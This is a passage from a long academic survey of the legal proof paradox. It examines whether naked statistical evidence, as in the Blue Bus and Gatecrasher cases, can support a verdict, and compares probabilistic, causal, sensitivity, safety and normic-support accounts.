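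Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, who reject legal probabilism, argued in 2007 that likelihood ratios depend on reference classes too. The strength of a DNA match depends on how common the profile is, and a profile might occur in one person in ten in one population and one in a hundred million in another. No natural fact determines which population to use, so they concluded that the ratio is an arbitrary measure of the evidence's value. Nance replied that experts already work with several populations and report a range.

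This problem doesn't explain what is wrong with *naked statistics* in particular, though, because, as Mike Redmayne pointed out, every judgment about evidence faces it. A witness belongs to the class of witnesses who give detailed descriptions and perhaps also to the class who fidget, and the two classes may have quite different records of accuracy. If an unsettled reference class were enough to defeat the plaintiff's claim in Blue Bus, it would also defeat a claim supported by an eyewitness.

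A probabilist can also try to solve the problem. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but this doesn't settle the choice between two equally narrow classes. James Franklin would combine all the features that the data show to vary with the outcome. To estimate how much heroin Shonubi carried, he would count the fact that Shonubi was a courier bound for that airport, but not his job as a toll collector. Edward Cheng, a law professor, compares choosing a class to choosing a statistical model. A very broad class fits the data poorly, while a very narrow one picks up accidents of the few cases in it, and statisticians have standard measures for balancing these faults. Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, thinks no amount of narrowing can reach the individual, since a class with one member has lost the generality that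 made it useful. On this view, the demand for specific evidence comes from a political commitment to personal autonomy, not from statistics.

This objection does little to weaken the hypotheticals in their pure form. We know only that A was in the stands, so the crowd is the narrowest class for which statistics exist, and nobody is withholding better ones. The objection has more force in *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, where the company's share of the buses on Main Street at one in the morning could have been well below its share over a whole day.

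### How firm the number is

Two equal probabilities can differ in how easily new evidence would change them. Philosophers call a probability resilient if it would change little as more evidence came in. Perhaps a verdict should rest only on a resilient probability. The .96 in Prisoners is not resilient, since a single witness who saw the defendant standing aside could sharply lower it.

Arithmetic makes this less persuasive. Suppose the witness's statement is four times as probable if the defendant stood aside as it is if he joined in. The odds of guilt then drop from 24:1 to 6:1, and the probability to about .86, well short of .95. Suppose instead that the 24:1 had come from a fingerprint and a bloodstained shirt. The same testimony, if independent of that evidence, would still divide the odds by four, so statistics are no more fragile than other evidence in this respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia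 adds that further evidence could turn up in every case, and that the stories assume it won't. Even if a jury were assured that nothing new would emerge, the prison statistic would not feel like proof.

Statistics may be more fragile in the assumptions that connect them to the case. If most of the Blue Bus fleet was in the depot that night, the 80 per cent figure is irrelevant. Steele and Colyvan build their account on this kind of doubt, which they call meta-uncertainty. They define naked statistical evidence as a single line of evidence that yields a precise and fairly high probability through some obvious statistical model. That probability assumes the model is right, so it does not account for the chance that the model is wrong.

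Steele and Colyvan give the example of a DNA match. In 2004 investigators reopened the 1972 murder of a San Francisco nurse and compared DNA from her body with 338,000 profiles in a state database. They got one match, John Puckett, and an expert put the chance that a random person would match at 1 in 1.1 million. The match has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 million if the stored sample came from the killer and the laboratory made no mistake. Steele and Colyvan calculate that a 50 per cent chance that the sample came from someone else would reduce the ratio by at least half. They write that a 25 per cent chance of such an error leaves about a quarter of the ratio, but their own formula gives about three quarters.

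Halving a likelihood ratio of about a million would help few defendants, but the possibility of a false match lowers it far more. If laboratories wrongly report a match for one innocent person in a thousand, the ratio drops from 1.1 million to just under a thousand, and a rarer DNA profile would hardly raise it.

Other evidence can guard against only some of these errors. A second laboratory's report protects against a mistake in the first laboratory, but not if both tested the same contaminated sample. A second sample from the scene would help guard against contamination, but not against a fault in the science behind DNA matching. Steele and Colyvan think verdicts that rest on one statistic are risky because they have no such backup, and because an exact-looking figure distracts people from the vaguer ways it could be wrong. By contrast, jurors know without being told that witnesses lie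 and misremember.

On this account, reasonable people could put the probability against Rapid Transit anywhere from, say, .4 to .8, a range that includes the civil threshold of .5. Steele and Colyvan leave open what a court should do then. It might accept that either verdict is justified, or it might find liability only if every reasonable estimate passes the threshold. The stricter rule would explain why the bus cases fail, but in civil cases it makes the plaintiff lose whenever reasonable estimates fall on both sides of .5, even though the threshold was set there because wrongly refusing damages is about as bad as wrongly awarding them.

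This is probably the best explanation of what was wrong with Betty Smith's case, but it does little to explain why people treat an 80 per cent witness differently from an 80 per cent fleet, since both are single lines of evidence. Steele and Colyvan acknowledge this, and suspect that the experimental contrast may partly reflect how the stories direct attention. In Prisoners, they accept that random selection gives one correct probability. They suggest that the discomfort comes from punishing one man out of a hundred who are equally likely to be guilty, and report no strong intuition against convicting all hundred. Many readers will have such an intuition, since convicting all hundred would certainly punish an innocent man.

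### Is the likelihood ratio one?

Some probabilists keep Bayes' theorem but apply the standard of proof to a different part of it. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, proposes that civil courts compare the plaintiff's story with the defendant's and treat the two as equally probable at the start. The prior odds are then 1, and the plaintiff wins if the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds 1. In Blue Bus the ratio is about 1, because the company would own 80 per cent of the blue buses whether or not one of them ran the plaintiff off the road. Cheng allows that an accident involving a company's bus may be evidence that the company has many buses, but expects the effect to be small. In the rodeo case the ratio is 1 even if 999 of the thousand spectators climbed the fence.

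Sullivan extends the idea to every standard of proof. A ratio above 1 meets the preponderance standard, the threshold for clear and convincing evidence is somewhere between 1 and 10, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt requires at least 10. The theory fits the Wells effect, since the weigh attendant's entry has a ratio of 4 and the fleet share has a ratio of 1.

But a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, at 501 to 499 for the rodeo or 4 to 1 for the bus, so liability is still more probable than not. Cheng and Sullivan are rejecting the idea that a court should find for whichever side is more probably right, and this leads to results that are hard to accept. Sullivan describes a rodeo with one gatecrasher in a crowd of a thousand and a ticket agent who thinks she saw the defendant jump the gate. If the jury believes her, the defendant is liable, even though a likelihood ratio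 of 4 for her testimony would make the odds that he jumped only 4 to 999, a probability of .004. With 999 gatecrashers and no witness, he is not liable, even though the probability that he jumped is .999. If the last paying customer turns out not to have paid either, everyone becomes liable. Sullivan accepts these results on the ground that the question is what the evidence shows about this one spectator.

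Equal prior odds can also produce strange results with buses. Sullivan notes that Tribe's facts are consistent with a company that owns 8 blue buses and 990 red ones, and whose only rival owns 2 buses, both blue. The company owns 80 per cent of the blue buses, as the story requires. If one of its buses caused the accident, the chance that the bus was blue is 8 in 998, whereas a bus from the rival would certainly be blue. The colour therefore favours the company by a likelihood ratio of about 125 to 1, and a court that started with even odds would conclude that the company was almost certainly not responsible. If the court started instead with the fleet sizes, 998 to 2, the odds would be 4 to 1 that the company was responsible.

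Christian Dahlman denies that the ratio for naked statistics is 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he finds it significantly greater than 1 on plausible assumptions. Both sides can be right, because the ratio depends on what one counts as evidence.

Suppose 90 per cent of the crowd at an event gatecrashed. If the court treats that figure as background, the odds that A gatecrashed start at 9 to 1, and the only remaining evidence is that A was present. Everyone in the crowd was present, whether they paid or gatecrashed, so this evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

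Suppose the court knows only that A attended some event, that half of all events have 10 per cent gatecrashers and half have 90 per cent, and that all events draw crowds of equal size. The probability that A gatecrashed is .5. The court then learns that A's event had 90 per cent gatecrashers. Nine in ten of all gatecrashers attend such events, but only one in ten of all payers do. The likelihood ratio is .9 divided by .1, or 9, which raises the probability that A gatecrashed from .5 to .9.

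Marcello Di Bello argued in 2019 that the ratio is unknown, rather than 1 or greater than 1, because it varies with the background information. It does vary. The table changes only how common events with 90 per cent gatecrashers are, and all other events have 10 per cent.

| Share of events with 90% gatecrashers | Odds that A gatecrashed, before learning which kind of event | Likelihood ratio of learning it was a 90% event | Odds afterwards |
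|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 to 1 | 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Nine in ten | 4.6 to 1 | 2 | 9 to 1 |
| Half | 1 to 1 | 9 | 9 to 1 |
| One in ten | 0.22 to 1 | 41 | 9 to 1 |

Someone who does not know how common gatecrashing is at other events cannot say which ratio is right. But the last column never changes, because once the court knows the count for A's own crowd, the mix of other events no longer matters. Not knowing the ratio is therefore a poor reason to call the probability against A unknown, and a court that looks at the probability does not need to settle the dispute. Urbaniak and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-theoretic and risk-based approaches to naked statistical evidence*, criticise Di Bello on other grounds, saying that the argument works only in a rather narrow context and does not match how expert witnesses have to formulate their opinions.

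The ambiguity is a bigger problem for Cheng and Sullivan, because their verdicts depend on the likelihood ratio. *Forensic identification* (2012) also notes that, for forensic evidence generally, this ratio can change when information moves from the background to the evidence. Lazic explicitly allows base rates to go in either place. A likelihood standard therefore needs a rule about which information goes where. Sullivan's rule of thumb, taken from a common definition of naked statistics, is that information belongs with the prior odds if the event in dispute did not create it.

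That is easy to apply to a fleet of buses, which existed before the accident. It is harder to apply to the rodeo, where A's own entry is one of the thousand that produced the count. Sullivan says the ticket box would look the same whether or not A paid, which is true if the total is fixed in advance. But if each spectator independently had an even chance of paying, a total of 499 payments requires 499 of the other 999 people to have paid if A gatecrashed, and 498 if A paid. The first is more probable by a factor of 501 to 499, or 1.004. The count is then very weak evidence that A gatecrashed, and a standard that requires only a ratio above 1 would let the organisers win.

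### Profiles and particular crimes

A likelihood ratio also depends on the hypothesis, and Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) use this in *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence* to argue against profiling evidence. They mean evidence that the defendant has a stable characteristic, such as a criminal record, that is common among people who commit the type of crime charged. They exclude the Gatecrasher and Prisoners cases because being in a particular crowd has only an incidental connection with wrongdoing.

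On a simple calculation such evidence looks strong. If people with previous convictions commit 80 per cent of burglaries and make up 1 per cent of the population, a previous conviction has a likelihood ratio of about 80. In *United States v. Vue*, a 1994 drug case in Minneapolis, the authorities' figures showed that people of Hmong ancestry were involved in 95 per cent of smuggling cases there and made up 6 per cent of the population, for a ratio of about 15. The defendants were two Hmong brothers, and a package of drugs had come to their address. If the package alone made their guilt 50 per cent probable, adding their ancestry would raise it above 90 per cent.

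Di Bello and colleagues reply that these ratios concern the generic hypothesis that the person commits this type of crime at some time or other, whereas a criminal court has to decide whether the defendant committed this crime at this time and place. Daytime burglars in rich neighbourhoods, for example, may be quite unlike burglars in general. Without figures for the particular kind of burglary, they argue, nobody knows how probable the profile is if the defendant did it, so nobody knows the ratio.

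The distinction is a good one, but their own numbers do not support the conclusion that profiles prove nothing about a specific crime. In their illustration, the share of burglars with previous convictions ranges from 40 per cent in wealthy areas by day to 95 per cent in poor areas at night. Since 1 per cent of the population has such convictions, the specific ratio lies between 40 and 95. A court that could not tell which kind of burglary it was dealing with would still know that the ratio was at least 40. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the specific ratio as close to 1, which would require the burglars in question to be hardly more likely than anybody else to have a criminal record.

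Simple arithmetic may explain more of the unease. If 1 per cent of a town's 100,000 people have previous convictions, that is 1,000 people. If there is an 80 per cent chance that one of them committed a particular burglary, and nothing else distinguishes them, each has a 1 in 1,250 probability of being guilty.

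## Whether evidence must depend on the fact it proves

Suppose the fleet share makes it 80 per cent probable that a Blue Bus Company bus hit the plaintiff. Many lawyers would still say she has brought the wrong kind of evidence. They want individualized evidence, such as eyewitness testimony or a smear of paint, which concerns this defendant or this accident and not merely a group. The obvious objection is that testimony and paint rest on statistics too.

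### Is all evidence statistical?

A court believes a witness who reports a blue bus because people are usually right about the colours of large objects. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare a witness who is 70 per cent reliable with a company that owns 70 per cent of the buses. Of every hundred buses that the witness calls blue in similar conditions, about thirty belong to somebody else. In both cases, the court is reasoning from a group of buses of which 70 per cent are blue. Tribe conceded in a footnote that all factual evidence is "ultimately 'statistical'". Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, reports that commentators very commonly make this point to show that the demand for individualized evidence is muddled.

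The fleet share tells the court that this particular bus was probably blue, so pointing out that the witness is talking about this bus does little to distinguish the two kinds of evidence. Enoch and colleagues therefore treat the phrase "about the individual" as a label for the puzzle, not an answer to it. They find a similar point in a 1987 article by the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman, who leaned towards giving up the distinction and attributing the intuition to cognitive biases.

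Scholars also disagree about whether courts treat statistical evidence differently from individualized evidence. Enoch and Fisher, in *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, write that courts often treat statistical evidence as inadmissible even when it is as probative as individualized evidence. Pardo (2026), in *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*, says that American case law contains no such general distinction, and cites work by Ronald Allen and Christopher Smiciklas. In *Critical Method for the Evaluation of Evidence* (2022), Allen says that much of the philosophical work on evidence is of little value for understanding the American legal system. Whatever courts do now, they would have a good reason to treat the witness and the fleet share differently only if the witness's report has some relation to the accident that the fleet share lacks.

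### Causes and guarantees

Thomson thinks the relation missing from statistical evidence is causal. In her version of the story, Red Cab runs six of every ten cabs in town, Green Cab runs the rest, and Mrs Smith saw only that a weaving cab forced her off the road. Suppose a bystander says the cab looked red. If it was red, its colour explains why it looked red to him, so the fact helped cause the evidence. Evidence can also describe a cause of the fact. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening and it had turned into a drunken brawl, this would help to explain why one of its cabs caused the crash. The evidence and the fact can also share a cause. If a red cab hit a parked car four blocks further on and its driver seemed drunk, his drunkenness would explain both collisions. Red Cab's share of the town's cabs has none of these connections with the crash.

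On Thomson's account, statistics can be individualized evidence. A rejected job applicant might show that an employer's workforce differs sharply in racial composition from the local population. These statistics count as individualized because an intention to discriminate would explain both that difference and the rejection. Conversely, Betty Smith's evidence against Rapid Transit included no statistics, and Thomson suggests that the court's real concern was the lack of a causal connection.

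The case against a verdict based on the fleet share then goes as follows:

1. Evidence against a defendant is individualized when it has an appropriate causal connection with the defendant's having caused the harm.
2. If that connection really holds, the evidence guarantees that the defendant caused the harm.
3. Without a guarantee, a jury that finds against the defendant is merely lucky if its verdict is true.
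4. A verdict imposes a penalty or a debt, and it is unjust to impose one when only luck would make the verdict true.
5. The fleet share has no such causal connection with the accident.

A verdict against Red Cab based only on its share of the cabs would therefore be unjust, even if a Red Cab driver was responsible.

Thomson supports the third premise with lottery examples. Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery. He can be 95 per cent confident that Bert will lose, but he doesn't know it. Alice knows that the seller tore up the stub of Bertha's only ticket and that the organisers will draw the winner from the stubs. The torn stub makes Bertha lose, so Alice has a much better claim to know the result. A jury with only statistics is in Alfred's position. In Thomson's criminal example, Tice fires ninety-five pellets at Summers, Simonson independently fires five,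 and one pellet kills Summers. The probability that Tice fired it is .95. Nobody can object to the reference class, because the hundred pellets are the only candidates, yet Thomson expects readers to be uneasy about convicting Tice of murder.

This gives Thomson a reply to the claim that all evidence is statistical. The more often things that are not red look red to the bystander, the less confident a jury should be that the cab's redness explains his report. These error rates help the jury judge whether a causal connection exists, whereas the fleet share gives it no connection to judge. On Thomson's account, a criminal jury must be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that the facts before it guarantee guilt, while a civil jury need only think it more probable than not that they guarantee liability.

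Thomson's civil rule is stricter than it looks. Suppose the two companies have equally many cabs, and a bystander makes out the colour 40 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses at random. He is right 70 per cent of the time. But when he says "red", there is only a 40 per cent chance that he says so because the cab was red, so under Thomson's rule Mrs Smith should lose. Gardiner, in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, doubts that a civil finding needs a guarantee, or even the chance of one.

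It is also unclear what the guarantee amounts to. Motive shows the difficulty, because it precedes the crime. A gambling debt counts as forward-looking evidence of theft if the debt led to the theft, but most people in debt don't steal, so the debt doesn't guarantee that this person did. The debt could be said to guarantee the theft whenever it caused it, since nothing can cause a theft that never happened. But as Gardiner points out, this is useless to a jury, which would have to know about the theft before it could know that the debt caused it. The same reasoning implies that there can never be individualized evidence against an innocent person, because guilt that doesn't exist can't cause anything, yet convincing eyewitnesses do sometimes testify against innocent people.

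Legal scholar Mike Redmayne called causation "murky", and some base rates do seem to cause crimes. In a case by the philosopher Michael Blome-Tillmann, which Gardiner retells, a venue sells ten seats and eighty people attend. Oppy walks past, sees people streaming through an open gate without paying, and joins them. The high rate of gatecrashing caused Oppy to gatecrash, and it is also the only evidence against him. This evidence is individualized under a literal reading of Thomson's account, although it looks no better than the evidence in Cohen's rodeo. Gardiner suggests that Thomson could separate the crowd's two roles. The crowd influenced Oppy by giving him an opportunity, but it counts against him only by making his guilt probable. This reply is plausible, but it depends mostly on what "appropriate" means in the first premise.

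Thomson also makes individualized evidence depend on how rare a description is. In one example, a witness sees a one-legged, left-handed, bald and extremely tall man commit a murder, and Mullins fits the description. If one man in ten million fits it and there are a billion men, then a hundred men fit it, so the probability that Mullins is the murderer is .01. Thomson holds that the testimony is not individualized evidence against Mullins, but would be if the description were so rare that only he fit it. Gardiner finds this too strict, because evidence can concern a particular person without excluding everybody else.

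### What the court would have believed otherwise

Enoch and colleagues reject the causal theory of knowledge behind Thomson's account and rely instead on sensitivity. A court's belief is sensitive if the court would most probably not have held it had it been false.

Two losing lottery tickets illustrate what it means for evidence to depend on the fact it proves. The owner of the first knows only that it had a one in a million chance of winning. The second is from a smaller lottery, and its owner has checked the winning numbers in a newspaper. Allowing for misprints, the probability that it won is also one in a million. Most people would say that only the second owner knows that the ticket lost. The newspaper would probably have shown if the second ticket had won, whereas the first owner would believe, based on the odds, that the first ticket had lost even if it had won.

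The same reasoning applies to the two versions of the bus case:

1. If a red bus had hit the plaintiff, Blue Bus would still have owned 70 per cent of the buses.
2. A court that relied only on the fleet share would then still have found against Blue Bus, so its finding is not sensitive.
3. If a red bus had hit the plaintiff, a witness who is right 70 per cent of the time would probably not have called it blue.
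4. A court that relied on this witness would then probably not have found against Blue Bus, so its finding is sensitive.
5. Other things being equal, a sensitive belief is better founded than one that is not.

The court therefore has better grounds when it relies on the witness, although the probability is the same. The partial-match experiment counted against Wells's similar explanation of how jurors behave, but sensitivity could still be a good reason to distinguish the two cases.

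Sensitivity cannot replace the probability threshold. Suppose Blue Bus ran only one in ten of the buses in town. If a witness who is right 70 per cent of the time reported a blue bus, the probability that the bus was blue would rise to only about .21. A finding based on her word could be sensitive and still probably be wrong. Enoch and Spectre, in *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, say they know of nobody who thinks sensitivity is enough for knowledge. They don't insist that it is necessary either, only that it explains the central cases well.

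The result of the test also depends on what one keeps the same when imagining that the defendant is innocent. If the person who committed an assault had stayed at home, there would usually have been no assault and no trial, so even a correct conviction based on bare statistics would count as sensitive. Enoch and Spectre therefore keep the crime and the trial and change only the defendant's guilt. They argue that this choice is not ad hoc, because what would have happened without a trial is irrelevant to a juror.

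This helps with the case of Oppy, which Blome-Tillmann also used against sensitivity. Had Oppy not gatecrashed, he would have walked on and no court would have convicted him, so the conviction appears sensitive. But if we keep the trial and the crowd fixed, the alternative is that Oppy paid for his seat, and the court would still have convicted him on the same figures.

In a harder case, also from Blome-Tillmann, Fern is the first to slip through the gate, and the others follow because they see her do it. Had she paid, the crowd would probably not have gatecrashed, and the venue would have had no statistic to use against her. The evidence against Fern is therefore sensitive, but a court that doesn't know she went first has no better reason to convict her than to convict anyone else in the crowd. One could also hold the crowd's behaviour fixed when imagining that Fern had paid, but that would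 ignore the kind of dependence the test is supposed to detect.

Individualized evidence can also fail the sensitivity test. A burglar's fingerprints might have been in the house anyway, because he was a friend of the owner. Evidence of motive usually fails too, since the debt would have existed whether or not the debtor stole. Enoch and colleagues reply that they are comparing good evidence of each kind, and that a good witness makes a finding sensitive while even an excellent fleet statistic doesn't.

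That reply still leaves a problem with mistaken verdicts. A false belief can never be sensitive, because the person holds it even though it is false. If the standard of proof required sensitivity, every wrongful conviction would violate the standard, however strong the evidence. Gardiner thinks a court can sometimes meet the standard and still convict an innocent person. This seems right, since the law does not demand certainty.

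### The charge of fetishism

Enoch and colleagues think courts should not care about sensitivity for its own sake. They ask which of two legal systems you would choose for your children. System A convicts only on sensitive evidence, or only when the court knows that the accused is guilty. System B has no such requirement but convicts fewer innocent people. They consider choosing System A a kind of fetishism, because a defendant suffers just as much from a mistake whichever kind of evidence led to it. At most, they would let knowledge or sensitivity decide between equally accurate systems.

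On this view, sensitivity explains why naked statistics make people uneasy but does not show that courts should refuse to rely on them. In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, the same three philosophers repeat that they never meant sensitivity to justify conclusions about the law of evidence. Their reason for treating statistics differently concerns deterrence.

The charge is strong in Blue Bus. Refusing to find against a company with an 80 per cent share would produce about sixty more mistakes in every hundred such accidents than finding against it. If sensitivity alone justified the refusal, it would have to be important enough to outweigh those mistakes.

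Gardiner nevertheless finds it plausible that sensitivity has legal value of its own, because a court ought to be able to say that it would have acquitted the defendant had he been innocent. Pardo suggests that some people would accept a very small loss of accuracy if it made courts far less likely to disbelieve witnesses out of prejudice. If those people are right, accuracy doesn't always come first. But the benefit in Pardo's example is fairer treatment of witnesses, which is much easier to value than the sensitivity of a finding about a bus.

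### How easily the court could have been wrong

People sometimes seem to know things even though their beliefs are not sensitive. In an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, someone drops a rubbish bag down a chute and soon afterwards believes it is in the basement. He would still believe this if the bag had snagged on the way down. But bags hardly ever snag, and he seems to know where it is. Sosa and others therefore prefer a condition called safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it.

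The philosopher Duncan Pritchard applies this idea to legal risk. People usually measure a risk by how probable the bad outcome is, but they can also ask how little would have to change for it to happen. A lottery ticket with a one in a million chance can still come close to winning, because only a few balls would have to fall differently.

The argument against Blue Bus verdicts has two premises. The first is that a court should not reach a verdict that could easily have been false. The second is that a verdict based on the company's share of the buses could easily have been false, because nothing remarkable has to happen for another company's bus to be on the road at the time of the accident. This is true whether the share is 80 or 99 per cent, which would explain why a higher probability makes little difference to people's reluctance to hold the company liable.

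However, this argument would also exclude evidence that is supposed to be acceptable in a civil case. A witness who mistakes red buses for blue ones three times in ten could easily have been wrong, so a rule strict enough to exclude the fleet share would exclude her testimony as well. Ross points out in *Recent work on the proof paradox* that safety also has the same problem with mistaken verdicts as sensitivity. On the usual definition, a false verdict is never safe, because what actually happened always counts as something that could easily have happened. A court misled by many convincing witnesses would therefore have broken the rule.

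Pardo argues, more modestly, that safety affects the probative value of evidence, meaning how strongly it supports one side's account over the other's, and that safety matters more to probative value than sensitivity does. In one of his examples, which Enoch and Spectre discuss, the law forbids possessing 500 grams or more of a drug. A chemist testifies that the defendant had over a kilogram, using a method that overestimates by at most about a gram. If the smallest change that would make the defendant innocent is a weight just below 500 grams, the finding is not sensitive, because the method would still have put him over the limit. But it is safe, because the method could not easily be wrong by half a kilogram.

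Enoch and Spectre reply that Pardo may have imagined the wrong alternative. Without the kilogram, the defendant might have had no drugs. Or the drug might come in 200-gram packets, so that he would have had 400 grams, which the chemist would have reported correctly. In either case the finding is sensitive. They say that if the details of the case really do make a weight just under 500 grams the nearest alternative, there is something problematic about the testimony. This is hard to accept, because a one-gram error could not affect a charge based on a kilogram.

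Pardo's examples about eyewitnesses are less decisive. In one, a witness correctly identifies a suspect's photograph but would have identified any photograph the police had shown. The identification has little value and is neither safe nor sensitive, so both conditions give the right answer. In another, only an elaborate disguise could have fooled the witness. Pardo says the identification is strong because it is safe, even though it is not sensitive. But it fails the sensitivity test only if the most likely alternative culprit was somebody in that disguise. If that culprit was an ordinary stranger, the witness would not have identified the defendant, so the identification is sensitive too.

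Enoch and Spectre also ask why courts should not simply require reliability if safety matters because it tracks reliability. Pardo answers that a trial compares the parties' explanations, so what matters is whether the evidence would be reliable in the particular situations they are arguing about. This is a reasonable point about weighing evidence, but it doesn't show that a reliable fleet statistic is too weak for a verdict. Pardo also doesn't offer safety as a complete theory of proof.

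The accuracy objection also applies to safety. An innocent defendant has good reason to care how often courts convict people like him, and he would take little comfort in hearing that his wrongful conviction had required a bizarre series of events. A defender of safety could answer that mistakes that happen often are usually ones that could easily happen, so accuracy and safety tend to agree. They differ mainly when mistakes could easily happen but very rarely do, as in a large lottery, where insisting on safety means rejecting evidence that is almost never wrong.

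### Random picking

*Statistical Evidence is Random Picking Evidence* tries to make precise the idea that individualized evidence is about the individual. It proposes that random picking distinguishes bare statistical evidence from individualized evidence, and that the standard examples look paradoxical because they obscure the random picking to varying degrees.

The random picking is explicit in Prisoners, and the rodeo organisers could just as well have sued any other spectator instead of A. The proposal also seems to handle Fern better than sensitivity does. Her behaviour produced the statistic, but a court that knows only the crowd size and the number of tickets sold has no more reason to pick her than anyone else.

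Random picking is harder to find in Blue Bus, where the plaintiff sues the company because it has the largest share. One could say that the accident in effect picked a bus at random from those on the road. But a sceptic can equally describe the witness's report as a random draw from the reports she might have made, 70 per cent of which would be right. A defender of the proposal has to explain why it is objectionable to treat the bus as a random draw but not the report. An obvious answer is that the report, unlike the company's share of the buses, depends on the colour of the bus, but that brings back causation or sensitivity.

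## Normality, ruled-out alternatives, knowledge and belief

Sensitivity and safety began as attempts to say what knowledge requires, and philosophers often test such attempts on lotteries. Suppose you hold one ticket in a fair lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner. The organisers have drawn the winner, but you haven't heard the result. You can be 99 per cent confident that your ticket lost, but most philosophers would say that, like Thomson's Alfred, you don't know it, even if it did lose. Thomson thought a jury with only statistical evidence was in the same position.

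In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, Martin Smith compares the ticket holder with a walker who sees a dog disguised as a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the meadow. The walker happens to be right, because a real sheep is hidden behind a hill, but he doesn't know that there is one. The fault lies only in his circumstances, since the same view of a real sheep would have given him knowledge. The ticket holder's circumstances had no such fault. The draw was fair and the ticket lost, as the odds suggested it would, so the fault must be in the evidence. If that is right, a court should be able to detect the fault by examining the evidence, without first knowing whether the defendant did it.

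### Mistakes that need explaining

Smith calls the missing property normic support. Evidence normically supports a claim if a case where the evidence is true and the claim is false would need more explanation than a case where both are true. An outcome can be rare without being abnormal in this sense. It would be unusual for ticket 72 to win, but its win would need no explanation, since some ticket had to win.

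Suppose an eyewitness says that a Blue Bus Company bus hit the plaintiff. If she is wrong, there must be some explanation. Perhaps she hallucinated, lied because of a grudge, or saw another company's bus with a Blue Bus logo on it. Suppose instead the evidence is that the company runs 90 per cent of the buses. If another company's bus hit the plaintiff, no such explanation is needed, because other companies' buses use the road too. Her testimony therefore normally supports the company's liability, while the fleet share does not.

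Smith's counterpart to Prisoners is a riot in which a hundred people carry televisions out of a shop and the till shows that only one of them paid. Police catch Joe with a television. The probability that he stole it is .99, but he could be the customer who paid, and that would need no explanation either. Smith proposes that a court may find against a defendant only if all the evidence together normically supports the finding. A probability threshold can, and probably should, stay alongside this requirement, because witnesses can go wrong in so many ways that testimony may normically support a claim that is not very probable.

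This standard allows for mistaken verdicts, which were a problem for sensitivity and safety, because a sincere-looking witness gives normic support whether or not she is right. The court can also tell that she gives this support, but it cannot tell whether she would have lied if the bus had been red.

Enoch and colleagues make the same objection to this standard as to sensitivity, that a defendant suffers just as much from one kind of mistake as from the other. Gardiner answers that a court which convicts an innocent man on statistics can only tell him that some mistakes are to be expected, and that this wrongs him. This answer has some force, though a man imprisoned because a witness hallucinated may not feel much better treated. Ross (2022) notes in *The Foundations of Criminal Law Epistemology* that adding a requirement to an existing threshold can only reduce the number of wrongful convictions.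 But it will also free some guilty people, and that needs a justification.

Gardiner also objects to the definition on technical grounds. Grass is green in almost every normal situation, so if it were not green, that would need an explanation whatever else was true. A fact about the hind paws of polar bears would then normically support the claim that grass is green. The definition apparently needs a further condition to ensure that the evidence is relevant to the claim.

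Michael Blome-Tillmann, in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, argues that statistics sometimes do give normic support. In his example, climate change threatens 98 per cent of insects but not the bark beetle, and one naturally wants to know why the beetle is an exception. If someone drew an insect at random and got the bark beetle, the result would need no explanation. So the exceptions in lotteries may be unremarkable because of random selection, not because of statistics as such.

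Blome-Tillmann then removes the random selection from the Gatecrasher. A thousand people attend a bullfight, only 300 paid, and anonymous activists claim responsibility for the gatecrashing in leaflets. The organisers sue Luis, a 22-year-old student of political science who was in the crowd. Surveys show that 86 per cent of people aged 20 to 25 disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83 per cent of people with a background in the social sciences or humanities. The protest would explain Luis's presence if he gatecrashed, but if he paid, his presence would need some other explanation, such as that his sister was fighting the bull. The statistics therefore seem to give the claim that he gatecrashed normic support as well as a high probability, but a verdict against Luis looks as wrong as a verdict against A at the rodeo.

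In *Legal Standards of Proof*, Silva (2025) reports a referee's doubt about this example. Luis had some reason for attending whether or not he paid. The reason is harder to guess if he paid, but that does not mean his attendance needs more explaining. Silva therefore changes the story so that Luis belongs to a family that has protested at almost every bullfight for fifteen years. The security staff know all their faces and almost always turn them away, and the family then almost always gatecrashes. Luis himself has never attended a bullfight before. If he paid this time, something must explain how he got past the guards. Silva still thinks it would be unjust to hold him liable because of what his relatives do.

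To repair the account, Silva requires "goal-directed" normic support, which comes from knowing how this particular person or thing is disposed to behave when functioning properly. If you have watched your mother lock her car thousands of times, you can conclude that she locked it today, because you know that she means to and people normally do what they mean to. The organisers know the habits of Luis's family but not his own. The prosecutor in Prisoners likewise knows nothing about the defendant's character. Eyewitnesses pass the test because people have a general capacity to recognise what they see.

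The repair has an awkward result. In another of Silva's examples, a watch disappears from a boutique on a day when its only customers were an honest woman and a man with a long record of stealing from boutiques. Silva finds it rational to conclude that the man took it. A court that applied the repaired standard could conclude this too, unless a rule of evidence excluded his record. Silva leaves that exclusion to the rules on admissibility, so protecting people from being judged by their reputations depends heavily on those rules.

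The hardest case for Smith is a man connected with a crime only by a DNA match from a database search. Another person could share the profile by chance, and this would need no special explanation, so Smith's standard forbids a conviction however small that chance is. Smith accepts this result but doesn't claim that such convictions are illegitimate, and allows that someone might take them as a reason to reject the standard. Silva's version doesn't obviously help, because a laboratory that reports a coincidental match is working as it should.

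### Ruling out the alternatives

In *The Reasonable and the Relevant* (2019), Gardiner proposed that proving a claim means ruling out the relevant ways it could be false. The idea comes from a theory of knowledge on which, to know that a zoo animal is a zebra, you have to be able to rule out that it is a horse or an antelope but not, in ordinary circumstances, that it is a painted mule. On Gardiner's account, the standard of proof determines how far-fetched a possibility must be before a court may ignore it. A civil court has to address only fairly close possibilities, while a criminal court must also address more remote ones.

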